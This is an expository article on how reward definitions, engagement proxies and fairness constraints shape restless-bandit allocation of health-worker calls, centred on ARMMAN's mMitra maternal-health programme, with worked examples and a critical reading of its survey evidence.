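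In the three-woman example with γ = 0.9, a call to B gains 0.325 engaged weeks if she stays indefinitely but only 0.287 if she has four weeks left. The lower figure ranks her below C. This ranking is correct if the purpose is to produce engaged weeks, because B has fewer left. But a woman near the end of the programme may need its last messages as much as a newcomer needs its first. Counting only the weeks until she leaves also ignores any lasting benefit from what she learned.

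### Whom the default reward favoured in the 2021 trial

A reward that is the same for everyone still favours the women whom staff can most easily bring back to listening and keep there, because the ranking then depends only on the transition probabilities. Mate and colleagues recorded which women were selected under this reward in the first week of the trial.

| First week of calls | Bandit | Order of enrolment |
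|---|---|---|
| Calls to women who were not engaged | 100% | 64% |
| Clusters that the women came from | 4 | 20 |
| Not engaged when phoned, engaged by week seven | 31.2% | 13.7% |

The first row follows from the reward and the estimated effects of calls. An engaged woman already adds a point to the reward, and a call can only make her more likely to stay engaged. With more than 4,000 women not engaged and about 225 calls to make, staff were unlikely to get far enough down the list to call an engaged woman. An engaged woman with a dangerous pregnancy therefore had almost no chance of a call unless she asked for one.

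For a similar reason, the bandit chose women from only a few clusters. Women in a cluster shared their scores, so it worked through one cluster before moving to the next. In the first week it chose 60 women, all from one cluster, and in the second week it chose from seven clusters. Mate and colleagues found that it consistently chose clusters whose women had a high estimated chance of being engaged after a call. When women were called in order of enrolment, the mix of clusters was much like that of the whole group.

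The gap of 17.5 percentage points in the last row is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But, as explained earlier, the bandit chose women who had better prospects anyway.

Selection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose staff phone a group of women like A and a group of women like B, none of them engaged. Under the model, 36% of the first group and 15% of the second would be engaged six weeks later, compared with 29% and 13% without calls. About 16 points of the 21-point gap would therefore exist even if nobody phoned either group. These women are invented, so the example does not show how much of the real gap comes from selection.

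### People whom a call barely helps

The index formula does not include a person's need. A programme can account for need by giving a needier person a larger r, but r only multiplies the effect of a call. If a call makes no difference to someone, her index is zero however large r is.

When a call has little effect on a woman, the reward must give her engaged weeks a very large weight for her to be given priority. Suppose a fourth woman, D, has a 1% chance of returning without a call, a 2% chance with one, and a 50% chance of staying engaged from one week to the next. She is the least likely of the four to return without a call, so a list based on risk would put her first, but her index is only 0.016. Her engaged weeks would need a weight above 18 for staff to phone her before C, and above 60 for them to phone her before A.

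Leaving D out may be right if staff can offer only a call that doesn't work for her, because that call could help somebody else. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues warn that favouring a group that benefits little from contact can sharply reduce the total benefit. But D's low index applies only to the kind of contact in the model, so another kind might still help her. Verma and colleagues' 2026 account of SAHELI lists inconsistent access to phones and networks among the reasons women stop listening. Another call may do little for a woman who shares a phone, while a home visit might do more. If the model doesn't include visits, changing the reward won't reveal whether one would help.

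A programme could reserve some calls for women like D, whatever their indices. Group fairness objectives can also require a minimum level of help for a group. Both approaches change how the programme divides its calls, whereas a weight changes only how much the result counts.

### What counts as an engaged week

Someone has to define the states before assigning points to them. mMitra's rule, listening to more than 30 seconds of at least one message a week, reflects several choices about what matters.

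The reward records only whether a woman hears more than 30 seconds of a message, so it leaves out how much she listens in total. Mate and colleagues give the average length of a message as one minute, while Behari and colleagues give 115 seconds for the data they used. The threshold is therefore half of an average message by the first figure and about a quarter by the second. A woman who hears 31 seconds of one message earns the same point as a woman who hears every message to the end. A woman who hears 29 seconds of each of two messages earns nothing, though she has listened for almost twice as long as the first woman.

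Moving the engagement cut-off changes who appears to benefit from a call. Suppose a call would increase one woman's listening from 20 to 40 seconds a message, and another's from 40 to 110. With a cut-off of 30 seconds, the call appears to help only the first woman, because the second already counts as engaged. With a cut-off of 60 seconds, it appears to help only the second. A programme that counted total seconds would prioritise the second woman, because she gains 70 seconds and the first gains only 20. The women behave the same way under either cut-off, but the recorded transition probabilities differ, so a choice in the state definition can be mistaken for a fact about how women respond.

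Designers also choose how long each time step lasts. Verma and colleagues explain that SAHELI uses weekly steps because they fit ARMMAN's planning. A woman earns one point for each week in which she listens to at least one message, so listening to one message a week for four weeks earns four points, while listening to four messages in one week and none in the next three earns one.

The reward also doesn't depend on the content of the messages. A week in which a woman hears about danger signs before birth earns the same point as any other engaged week. A programme can use registration details to give each woman a fixed weight, but her stage of pregnancy changes while she is enrolled. The model's state would need to include that stage for the programme to value some weeks above others in advance. Jain and colleagues note that health experts may also want to respond to changes in a woman's risk,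 which would require adding risk to the state as well.

The two-level definition is also common outside ARMMAN. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) describes binary states as standard in public health applications, and its reward is the number of people adhering to a programme at each step. The definition needs little data, but it gives no value to improvements within a level.

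### Why two states cannot express diminishing returns

The first message that a woman hears in a week may be worth more to her than the third. A reward with *diminishing returns* would give less for each further improvement, but this requires more than two visible states, because two states allow only one improvement. For example, one of the rewards that the language model wrote for Behari and colleagues contains the term 4s², where s is 1 for an engaged week and 0 otherwise. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, this is the same as 4s. A square root would make no difference either, because any reward defined on only two states is a linear function of s.

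A third level would allow the reward to follow a curve. For example, a programme could give 0 points for no messages, 1 for one message and 1.5 for two or more. But it would need to estimate twelve transition probabilities for each kind of woman instead of four, and six of the twelve would be for weeks with a call.

Each further week of engagement may also be worth less than the one before. Suppose two women are not engaged and have the same transition probabilities, but one has listened in nine earlier weeks and the other has never listened. The two-state model gives them the same index, because neither the state nor the reward includes the number of weeks a woman has already listened. If the programme valued n engaged weeks at √n, the next engaged week would be worth 1 for the woman who had never listened and about 0.16 for the other.

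To plan with that value, the model has to include the number of engaged weeks so far. *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Restless Bandits* applies a curve to each person's total reward and adds the total so far to the state. If the curve is a straight line, the problem reduces to the standard one. Otherwise, the best action depends on a person's history, so the calculation needs more states. The programme needs no new transition probabilities, however, if past totals do not affect behaviour.

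A simpler approximation is to recalculate the weights each week, lowering a woman's weight as she accumulates engaged weeks. This would shift calls towards women who had listened little. But the standard index is calculated as if each new weight were permanent, so it would overstate the value of later weeks, when the weight would have fallen again.

The value a programme places on calling the same woman again can fall even if her response does not. She might respond just as well to her fifth call as to her first, and the programme could still decide to call somebody else next. The lower success rate of second calls in ARMMAN's pilot tests is instead a fact about behaviour, so it belongs in the transition probabilities. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) studies changes of that kind, in which people grow used to contact and later recover.

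If patients' states are hidden, a reward can be curved without a third level, because it can depend on the planner's belief about each patient. In *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions*, this belief is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient is in the good state. A programme could value the belief at its square root, so that raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 would count for more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. This would favour patients who had probably stopped taking their medicine, but it would also penalise information. A patient with an even chance of being in the good state would score 0.71. If a worker checked on two such patients without affecting them and found one in each state, they would score 1 and 0. Their average score would fall from 0.71 to 0.5, although neither patient's health had changed.

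## Does the outcome the model counts track health?

Weights and discount factors change how much an outcome counts, but they cannot correct for counting the wrong outcome. Health programmes usually count a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. For mMitra, the proxy is listening and the outcome is the health of mothers and babies. Some other programmes count something much closer to illness.

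### What different programmes count

The table lists seven programmes, roughly in order from measures of disease to measures of behaviour.

| Programme | What the reward counts | What it can miss | Used or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C treatment in US prisons | Burden of disease | How to weigh a prisoner's own illness against infections after release | Simulated |
| Community asthma care | Gains in patients' health | Effects outside the health measure, such as missed school | Simulated |
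| Liver cancer screening | Cancers found at an early stage | Whether the patient then gets treatment and lives longer | Simulated |
| Vital-sign monitors for mothers in Uganda | Vital signs within the normal range | Complications that do not show in vital signs, or that begin after discharge | Monitors piloted, allocation simulated |
| COVID-19 testing at Greek borders | Infected travellers without symptoms whom testing finds | How many further infections each discovery prevents | Used at 40 entry points |
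| Tuberculosis support in Kenya | Days on which a patient confirms taking the medicine | Doses taken but not reported, false reports, and cure | Service in use, new allocation simulated |
| mMitra | Weeks with more than 30 seconds of listening to a message | Whether a woman acts on what she hears | Used from 2022 to 2025 |

Prisons in the United States usually treat people with the most severe hepatitis C first, and give less weight to how long they have left to serve or whether they inject drugs. *Prioritizing Hepatitis C Treatment in U.S. Prisons* (Ayer, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a restless bandit to combine these factors. The model gives more weight to treatment capacity and time left to serve, according to HMP Global Learning Network. INFORMS's *Researchers identify method to prioritize treatment strategies in hepatitis C* describes protocols that could reduce infection, not a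 system that prisons have adopted.

In 2013, Deo, Iravani and colleagues allocated limited community asthma care appointments according to the expected gains in health. *Optimal Screening for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Lee, Lavieri and Volk, 2019) aimed to find as many liver cancers as possible at an early stage. Early detection is valuable mainly because it allows earlier treatment, but the model counts a detection the same whether or not the patient can get that treatment.

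The Mbarara Regional Referral Hospital in Uganda handles about 9,000 births a year and has piloted wireless monitors that track a mother's vital signs after birth. *Optimizing Vital Sign Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Maternal Care* (Boehmer, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for deciding when to move a monitor from one mother to the next. The reward is zero while all of a mother's vital signs are normal, and the penalty grows exponentially as they move further from normal. One mother with severely abnormal readings can therefore count for more than several with slightly abnormal ones.

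A monitor can improve health only by alerting a clinician, who may be too busy to come, so the benefit depends on staffing as well as on who wears the monitor. The main simulations used records of critical-care patients in Boston, whose vital signs may behave differently from those of women who have just given birth.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at the Greek border. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes it as a multi-armed bandit in which each arm is a type of traveller. Eva was designed to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible, while still testing some types of traveller about whom there was little data. Under this objective, finding a traveller who is about to infect many others counts the same as finding one who has nearly recovered.

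Keheala, a digital service in Kenya, asks people with tuberculosis to confirm on their phones every day that they have taken their medicine. Staff phone people who stop confirming, but on an average day about eight times as many patients qualify as staff can call. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (Baek, Boutilier and colleagues, 2023) uses pilot records to estimate how much a call would increase each patient's future confirmations, and assigns calls to the patients with the largest estimated increase. In simulation, this method matched the pilot's confirmation rate with less than half as many calls.

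Taking tuberculosis medicine is closely tied to health, because missed doses can lead to relapse and drug-resistant disease. Baek and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Keheala as a whole improved health outcomes. But the reward counts confirmations, so it could rise if a call persuaded someone who was already taking the medicine to report it more often.

Only the Greek system and ARMMAN's chose real people in routine operation, and both count something a programme can record within days. A reward based on disease, such as the one for hepatitis C, needs a model of disease progression to predict the benefit of treatment, and an error in that model can mislead the planner as much as a poor proxy can.

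### Earlier evidence on mMitra's messages

ARMMAN had evidence that its messages helped before it used a bandit. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies. Hegde and Doshi's randomised trial (2016) found that the messages improved mothers' knowledge of infant care and their babies' birth weight. Murthy and colleagues (2020) reported better knowledge and practices among low-income women in a pseudo-randomised trial, in which assignment to groups was not fully random.

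These studies support sending the messages, but they do not show how much one additional week of listening improves health, or for whom. The bandit's reward rests on assumptions about both. Comparing frequent listeners with other women would not show this either, because frequent listeners may also have more time, money or family support.

Dasgupta and colleagues were the first to try to link the bandit's service calls to health behaviour, in a study of 60,464 women who enrolled in late 2022. The bandit selected women in two groups, but staff phoned the selected women in only one group. The following autumn, staff surveyed selected women from both groups who had little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. The women selected in the phoned group had listened for about 7 seconds longer per message than those selected in the other group, but the 20-question survey gave no clear result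 (p = 0.13 for the total score).

Even that comparison was biased in favour of the calls. It used 218 pairs of women, and the women who had received calls were included only if their listening then rose relative to other women's, a condition their matches did not have to meet. Women whose listening rises may differ in other ways that affect their health, so this selection can produce a difference even if the calls have no effect. When the researchers compared all the matched women, the differences were smaller.

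In the preliminary study, women who had received calls gave better answers to one question, about how a baby responds when someone talks to it (p = 0.002). A similar question in the next survey showed no clear difference.

### The 2025 survey

Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, repeated the study with clearer questions and 34,453 women who enrolled between October and December 2023. They divided the women at random into two groups, balanced by stage of pregnancy and recent listening. Decision-focused learning selected 4,495 women in each group. Staff phoned the selected women in only one group, and 3,469 of them answered. The paper's text mentions about 12,000 calls, but that number does not fit these counts. It also appears in the preliminary study, so it may have been carried over from there.

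The survey was limited to women who gave birth after the service calls. Verma and colleagues (2026) report that staff phoned 3,024 women and completed 1,554 interviews, about three months after the expected date of birth. The interviewers did not know which women had received a service call. To compare the groups, the researchers paired women whose Whittle indices differed by less than 0.01.

In the eight weeks after the service calls, average listening rose by 3.6% among the women selected for calls and fell by 8.5% among those selected in the other group. The survey results were less clear. The table gives the three results that the researchers highlight and four others, with scores between 0 and 1.

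| Question | Service calls | No service calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 0.306 | 0.244 | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after the birth | 0.283 | 0.234 | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 0.836 | 0.766 | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 0.993 | 0.991 | 1.0 |
| Can name the pill that prevents anaemia | 0.431 | 0.457 | 0.47 |
| Knows how a baby reacts when spoken to | 0.724 | 0.697 | 0.41 |
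| Listened to mMitra's calls regularly | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.66 |

Verma and colleagues call the first three results significant, but the p-value for iron is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value for calcium is below it, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 12 percentage points. The 2025 paper also reports a 28% increase in calcium use, but the increase calculated from the scores in its results is 25%.

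The paper describes a survey of 23 questions but reports results for 22, and it mentions no correction for multiple tests. If the calls had no effect and the 22 answers were unrelated, there would be about a 68% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, and about a 30% chance of at least two. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises the smallest from 0.008 to 0.18, so none of the results would be significant. This correction is somewhat too strict for related questions, such as those about iron and calcium, but the individual p-values are still weak evidence that the calls had an effect.

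The published scores also leave out the 12,582 women who enrolled in December 2023, for whom the survey found no significant difference. The standard errors imply that the scores come from a little over 900 women. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that the December group already listened more, so extra listening may have taught them less. This is plausible, but leaving out a group that showed no clear effect makes the remaining results look stronger. The 2026 account repeats the scores without mentioning the exclusion.

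The birth-weight result probably reflects how many babies reached 2.5 kg, the usual cut-off for low birth weight. The researchers treat it as a test of whether mothers know their baby's weight, but a separate question covered that, and 99% of women in both groups said they knew. The answers that earned a point were 2.5 and more than 2.5, presumably in kilograms, so a mother who correctly reported a lighter baby earned nothing.

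On that reading, 16% of babies were below the cut-off with service calls and 23% without. That would be an important health benefit, but it is a very large effect for one phone call and a little more listening. Hegde and Doshi's trial found an effect on birth weight, but it tested the messages themselves, not a reminder to listen to them.

The two groups also differed because the service-call group contained only women who had answered a service call, while the comparison group included women who would not have answered. Pairing women by their Whittle index does not fully correct for this, because two women can have similar indices for different reasons. In the earlier three-woman example, if B's chance of returning after a call were 0.19, her index would be 0.304 and C's 0.297. The researchers could have paired them, even though B has a 5% chance of returning without a call and C has a 60%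 chance.

The survey relied on the women's own reports, and nobody measured illness or deaths. The two groups' recorded listening differed, but they gave almost the same answers about listening regularly, so the survey may be too imprecise to detect modest changes in behaviour.

If the service calls did increase calcium use, the conversation with a health worker might have encouraged women to take their tablets, whether or not they listened to more messages afterwards. The study also had no group in which staff phoned women at random, so it cannot show whether the bandit's choice of women affected health. Its random assignment and blinded interviews still make it the best evidence available on mMitra's service calls and health behaviour. It gives some reason to think that the calls increase supplement use after birth, but it does not establish how much an engaged week improves health.

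### Why a correct average can mislead the planner

Choosing women by how much a call increases their listening could be a poor way to improve health, even if later research proves that listening improves health on average. The women whose listening is easiest to increase may benefit least from listening.

In an invented example, Meera has two children and already takes calcium most days, while Asha is pregnant for the first time and rarely takes it. Meera responds more to a service call, but Asha learns more from each week of listening.

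| | Engaged weeks gained from a call | Extra days of calcium per engaged week | Extra days of calcium from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meera | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Asha | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If staff phoned both women, the programme would gain five engaged weeks and six days of calcium, or 1.2 days per engaged week. That average is correct for the two women together, but a planner who applied it to each would expect 4.8 days from phoning Meera and 1.2 from phoning Asha. With only one call to make, the planner would phone Meera and gain two days of calcium instead of the four from phoning Asha.

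More generally, let $\Delta_i$ be the engaged weeks that a call adds for woman i, and $h_i$ the health she gains from each of them. The average health gain from phoning N women is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i h_i=\bar{\Delta}\,\bar{h}+\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta,h),$$

where the bars denote averages and the last term is the covariance between the two quantities. For Meera and Asha, the product of the averages is about 5.6 and the covariance is about −2.6, which leaves the true average of 3 days. Evidence that listening usually helps shows only that $\bar{h}$ is positive. A planner who selects women with a large $\Delta_i$ also needs to know whether those women have a small $h_i$. If they have a large one, choosing by listening works better than the averages suggest.

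If staff knew each woman's $h_i$, they could weight her engaged weeks by it. Meera's weight would be 0.5 and Asha's 4, so they would phone Asha. The default reward gives both women a weight of 1, which assumes that an engaged week benefits everyone equally.

The evidence from mMitra doesn't settle whether this assumption does much harm. The researchers' explanation for the December group is that extra listening does less for women who already listen a lot. That supports phoning women who have stopped listening, as the bandit does. But among those women, the bandit selects the ones most likely to keep listening after a call, and they may have more support and less to learn.

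ARMMAN could test this by comparing the health effect of calls among women with higher and lower indices. Suppose the calls raised calcium use by 6 percentage points in one half of the ranking and not at all in the other. Judging by the precision of the 2025 survey, the programme would need about 6,400 interviews for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that widely used risk scores that relied on the cost of patients' care as a proxy for health reflected racial disparities. Sicker people's care may cost more on average, but cost also depends on how much care people can get, so a score based on it can overlook people who are ill and underserved.

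A proxy can also mislead a planner about which kind of contact to use. Judging by the Kilkari records, a planner who counted only listening would value a home visit at about three reminder calls. But a health worker who visits a pregnant woman may also notice a dangerous symptom, and listening records would not include that benefit.

### Why programmes use proxies anyway

The main argument for a proxy is that the outcomes people care about most are rare and slow to appear. Suppose one woman in 1,000 died and service calls cut that risk by a quarter. A trial would need about 220,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. At SAHELI's rate of 1,000 calls a week, phoning one group would take more than four years. Detecting a rise in calcium use from 24% to 30% would take about 850 women in each group. Staff can see within a week whether a woman has listened.

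Delay also makes it hard to know which decision caused an outcome. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, study rewards for intensive care, where staff don't learn whether a patient survives until the end of the stay. By then the patient may have received dozens of treatments. A baby's health three months after birth likewise depends on many events besides one service call. Zhao describes mortality as an important but sparse measure, and warns that the easier alternatives also have faults. Rewarding short hospital stays can encourage early discharge, and rewarding adherence ignores whether the treatment is any good.

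These are good reasons to use a proxy, but they do not make it accurate. A programme could use listening to choose each week's calls and check at longer intervals whether those calls improve health. Zhao recommends that studies explain the evidence linking a proxy to patients' benefit and report the effect of changing the reward among their main results.

Another option is to use an early signal without making it a goal. In *potential-based reward shaping*, which Xu and colleagues describe, the designer gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when a person moves from s to s′. Over T steps, the discounted total of these additions is

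$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

When the additions are summed, all the values of Φ between the first and the last cancel. If Φ is zero once the programme ends, the sum depends only on the person's starting state, which no policy can change. The additions can speed up learning, but they don't change the best policy.

The default reward for mMitra differs from a shaping reward because its points do not cancel. A woman who is engaged for ten weeks earns ten points, apart from discounting, even if her health does not benefit. With shaping, she would earn about a point when she started listening and lose a point when she stopped, and only the reward for health would affect the choice of policy. The programme would still have to measure health eventually.

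Xu and colleagues use the form of this method without its guarantee. They penalise intensive treatment and reward stable vital signs and laboratory results as a stand-in for survival, so these early signals become part of the goal again.

### Giving weight to both engagement and blood sugar

A programme that can measure both engagement and health can reward both. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) models a digital diabetes programme this way, mainly to study how to share help fairly between groups. Each month, the model records whether a patient is responding to staff, is enrolled but not responding, or has left permanently. It also records whether the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, is below 8.

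A patient earns a point for being enrolled and a point for having HbA1c below 8, and the planner chooses how much each counts:

$$R=\alpha\,R_{\text{enrolled}}+(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{blood sugar}}.$$

The reward depends only on blood sugar when α = 0 and only on enrolment when α = 1. When α = 0.25, someone who is enrolled but has high blood sugar earns 0.25 points, and someone who has left the programme but has healthy blood sugar earns 0.75.

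The table, calculated from the model's settings, shows why the choice matters. It gives the first effects of contacting a patient of one sex who is enrolled but not responding and has high blood sugar. The figures are similar for the other sex.

| Age | Increase in the chance of still being enrolled next month | Increase in the monthly chance of reaching healthy blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 30–44 | 9.2 points | 1.0 point |
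| 45–54 | 6.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 55–64 | 4.7 points | 5.4 points |

A planner who looked only at these first effects would contact the youngest patients to increase enrolment and the oldest to improve blood sugar. The same pattern appeared with Meera and Asha, where the person whose proxy was easier to improve gained less in health. But the age differences in the last column come largely from assumptions. Killian and colleagues lacked suitable records from digital programmes, so they assumed that responding to staff raises the monthly chance of reaching healthy blood sugar by 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on age. They took dropout rates from a diabetes prevention programme that mostly met in person.

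In a simulation of 300 patients over 20 months, with enough staff to contact 60 patients a month, setting α to 0.25 increased engagement by roughly 10% with almost no loss in blood sugar control. In this model, a programme focused mainly on health can therefore also keep more patients enrolled. The simulation does not identify the right value of α, because that depends on how much a month of enrolment is worth compared with a month of healthy blood sugar.

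If enrolment matters only as a means to better health, α should be zero. The planner would still try to keep patients enrolled, because patients who leave cannot receive help later in the model. Rewarding enrolment as well would count that benefit twice. A positive α makes sense if the programme values enrolment for other reasons, or if enrolment has health benefits that HbA1c does not measure or that appear after the 20 months.

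SAHELI's model had no health state, so the only way to give listening any value was to reward it directly. To use a mixed reward, ARMMAN would need to know how each woman's health or behaviour changes during the programme. It collects listening records every week but has interviewed only a small share of the women about their health.

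## Which rewards and constraints make the allocation fair?

A programme that measured health perfectly would still have to decide how to share the gains. It might aim to give everyone a similar chance of a call, help everyone end up doing similarly well, or give each person calls in proportion to how much she benefits from them. These aims conflict because people differ in how well they do without calls and in how much a call helps them.

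Four women from the earlier examples show how much they conflict. A responds well to a call, B is hard to reach, C usually comes back without one, and D rarely listens whatever staff do. Suppose staff can make one call a week, and each woman has a fixed chance p of getting it, whether or not she is listening at the time. In the long run, the share of weeks in which she is engaged is

$$E(p)=\frac{m_0}{1-m_1+m_0},\qquad m_0=(1-p)a_0+p\,b_0,\quad m_1=(1-p)a_1+p\,b_1.$$

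Here $m_0$ is her average chance of being engaged next week if she is not engaged now, and $m_1$ is her average chance if she is. D's chance of staying engaged is 50% with or without a call.

The table compares several ways of sharing out the weekly call. Two of them use a *social welfare function*, a rule that combines several people's outcomes into one number. *Maximin* makes the worst-off person's outcome as good as possible, and *Nash welfare* makes the product of the outcomes as large as possible. (Planners can also use these functions to combine conflicting instructions.)

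| Rule | Chance of the call: A, B, C, D | Share of weeks engaged: A, B, C, D | Average number engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | – | 33%, 14%, 67%, 2.0% | 1.16 |
| Largest total | 67%, 33%, 0%, 0% | 69%, 25%, 67%, 2.0% | 1.63 |
| Equal chance | 25% each | 52%, 23%, 70%, 2.4% | 1.47 |
| At least 10% each, then largest total | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 67%, 21%, 68%, 2.2% | 1.58 |
| In proportion to benefit | 52%, 32%, 14%, 2% | 64%, 25%, 69%, 2.0% | 1.60 |
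| Nash welfare | 34%, 52%, 0%, 14% | 56%, 31%, 67%, 2.2% | 1.56 |
| Maximin | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 33%, 14%, 67%, 3.8% | 1.18 |

The Whittle index would produce a higher total than any of these rules, because it directs calls to women in the weeks when they are not listening. But D would never get a call, because the other three women rank above her even when they are listening.

### Guaranteeing a chance of a call

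In *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) argue that index methods either ignore fairness or encourage it without guaranteeing it. Their policy keeps each person's chance of a contact between a lower limit l and an upper limit u at every step, and maximises the total reward within those limits. The lower limit is above zero, so everyone always has some chance of a contact.

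In the four-woman example, a lower limit of 10% reduces the gain from calling by about a tenth. B loses more than A, with her chance of a call falling from 33% to 20%. Most of what she loses goes to C and D, who gain little from it. An equal lottery gives half the calls to C and D, and those calls produce only an eighth of the gain.

Killian and colleagues raise the same objection, using the example of a diabetes programme that lends out blood-sugar monitors. If every group must get its share, some monitors go to self-motivated patients who would improve without them, and patients who respond slowly to a monitor do not keep one long enough.

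A weekly chance of a call also does not guarantee one by any particular date. If ARMMAN had drawn its 225 weekly calls at random from the 7,668 women in the 2021 trial group, about 35% of them would still have had no call after 35 weeks. If it had called them in turn, every woman would have had a call by then.

Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, guarantee contacts within a period instead. Every person must get at least η contacts in any L consecutive steps:

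$$\sum_{t=u}^{u+L-1}a_{i,t}\ \ge\ \eta\qquad\text{for every person } i \text{ and every starting step } u.$$

The algorithm selects people by Whittle index until someone's guarantee is about to be broken. That person then replaces the lowest-ranked person on the week's list. Waiting until the last moment is provably optimal under certain conditions on the transition probabilities.

Li and Varakantham simulated 100 people with 10 contacts available per step. Under the index, almost half of the people received no contacts in 1,000 steps, while about 30% received more than 50 each. Guaranteeing everyone two contacts in every 50 steps ends this exclusion, but it can use 200 of the 500 contacts available in that time. Guaranteeing each woman in the 2021 trial group one call in 35 weeks would have used nearly the whole budget, and one call in 70 weeks would have used about half.

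Li and Varakantham argue for a guarantee mainly on the grounds that people who never hear from a health worker may reach a state in which a call no longer helps, so the planner keeps passing them over. This is plausible, but the basic two-state model leaves it out because it does not track how long staff have ignored someone. If neglect does make people harder to help, some early calls would be worthwhile in a model that included this effect, even without a fairness rule.

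A programme can also apply the guarantee to a region by counting the contacts of everyone who lives there. This prevents the planner from abandoning a whole community, but one person could still receive all of the region's contacts.

Singh, Tambe and Taneja, in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, use a penalty instead of a fixed minimum. The penalty grows as the mix of women selected for calls moves away from the mix of women enrolled. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

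$$D=\sum_{g}p_g\log\frac{p_g}{q_g},$$

where $p_g$ is group g's share of the women selected and $q_g$ is its share of everyone enrolled. If two groups are equally large, D is 0 when they share the calls equally, 0.02 when they split them 60–40, and 0.37 when they split them 90–10. The penalty therefore tolerates small imbalances and discourages large ones. They tested it on data from a maternal-health programme.

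Ranking people by index also treats near-equals very differently, since the last woman above the cut-off gets a call and the next one does not. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies a rule that people with similar characteristics must have similar chances of selection, which prevents abrupt changes at a cut-off. The paper deals with bandits whose arms do not change state, but the rule would matter in a programme such as ARMMAN's, where a very small difference in index between two clusters can redirect a hundred calls.

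Fairness can also apply to the staff. *Fairness for Workers Who Pull the Arms* (Biswas, Killian and colleagues, 2023) limits the difference in workload between any two workers.

### Calls in proportion to benefit

Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, object that a universal minimum ignores differences between people. They propose that each person's chance of a contact should be proportional to a measure of benefit, which they call merit:

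$$\mu_i=E_i(1)-E_i(0).$$

This is the share of time that person i would spend in the good state if staff contacted her at every step, minus the share if they never did. C is engaged in 67% of weeks without any calls, so a rule based on her level of engagement would reward her for something the calls did not cause. The difference gives her a merit of only 0.12, against 0.44 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.02 for D. Dividing each merit by the total of 0.84 gives the chances in the table. The full method lets the programme apply an increasing function to μ before dividing.

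In this example, the proportional rule achieves 93% of the largest gain possible with fixed chances, and everyone has some chance of a call. But D's chance is only about 2% a week. The rule gives little chance of a call to people whom a call barely helps, and it is not based on how badly someone is doing.

Merit also does not depend on a person's current state. A would get just over half of all the calls, and 64% of her calls would come in weeks when she was already listening.

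The proportions can become impossible to meet when staff make more than one call. With two calls a week, A's chance of being called would have to be 103%. Sood and colleagues therefore prove their main result for one contact at a time, and test the version with several contacts only in experiments. Their algorithm learns the transition probabilities as it goes. They prove that its total departure from the fair proportions over T rounds grows no faster than √(T ln T), so the average departure per round shrinks towards zero.

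Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a weaker requirement, that a planner never give one person a higher probability of contact than another whose contact has greater long-term value. To satisfy it, they draw people at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{c v_i}$, where $v_i$ is the long-term value of contacting person i and c is a positive number that the programme chooses.

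How evenly the chances are spread then depends mostly on c. If we use the four women's indices when none is engaged as rough values, c = 0.1 gives each woman a 24% to 26% chance of the call. With c = 2, the chances are 60%, 16%, 15% and 9%, and with c = 10, A gets the call 99.7% of the time. All three lotteries satisfy the rule. As Sood and colleagues point out, it guarantees nobody a minimum, so a programme could follow it and still almost never phone B.

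### Making outcomes more equal

Giving everyone an equal chance of a call leaves behind people who start out worse off. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) studies how to divide a set of resources once among people who start with unequal amounts. A common standard of fairness, envy-freeness up to one resource, requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own after one resource is removed from that other share. Boehmer and Kreisel show that a direct version of this standard may be impossible to meet when starting positions count. They propose a weaker standard, and a planner can always find an allocation that meets it quickly.

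Equality of outcome has a different problem when some people barely benefit from calls. In the four-woman example, maximin permanently gives D every call. Her engagement rises from 2.0% to 3.8% of weeks, but she is still the worst off, and B, who was engaged in only 14% of weeks to begin with, gets no calls.

Nash welfare gives B more calls than A because B starts from a lower level, so the same improvement is proportionally larger. It gives C none, but it gives D 14% of the calls because a call every week would nearly double her engagement. The product rises by the same factor whether someone goes from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, so Nash welfare can allocate calls to people who are doing very badly even when they would improve very little.

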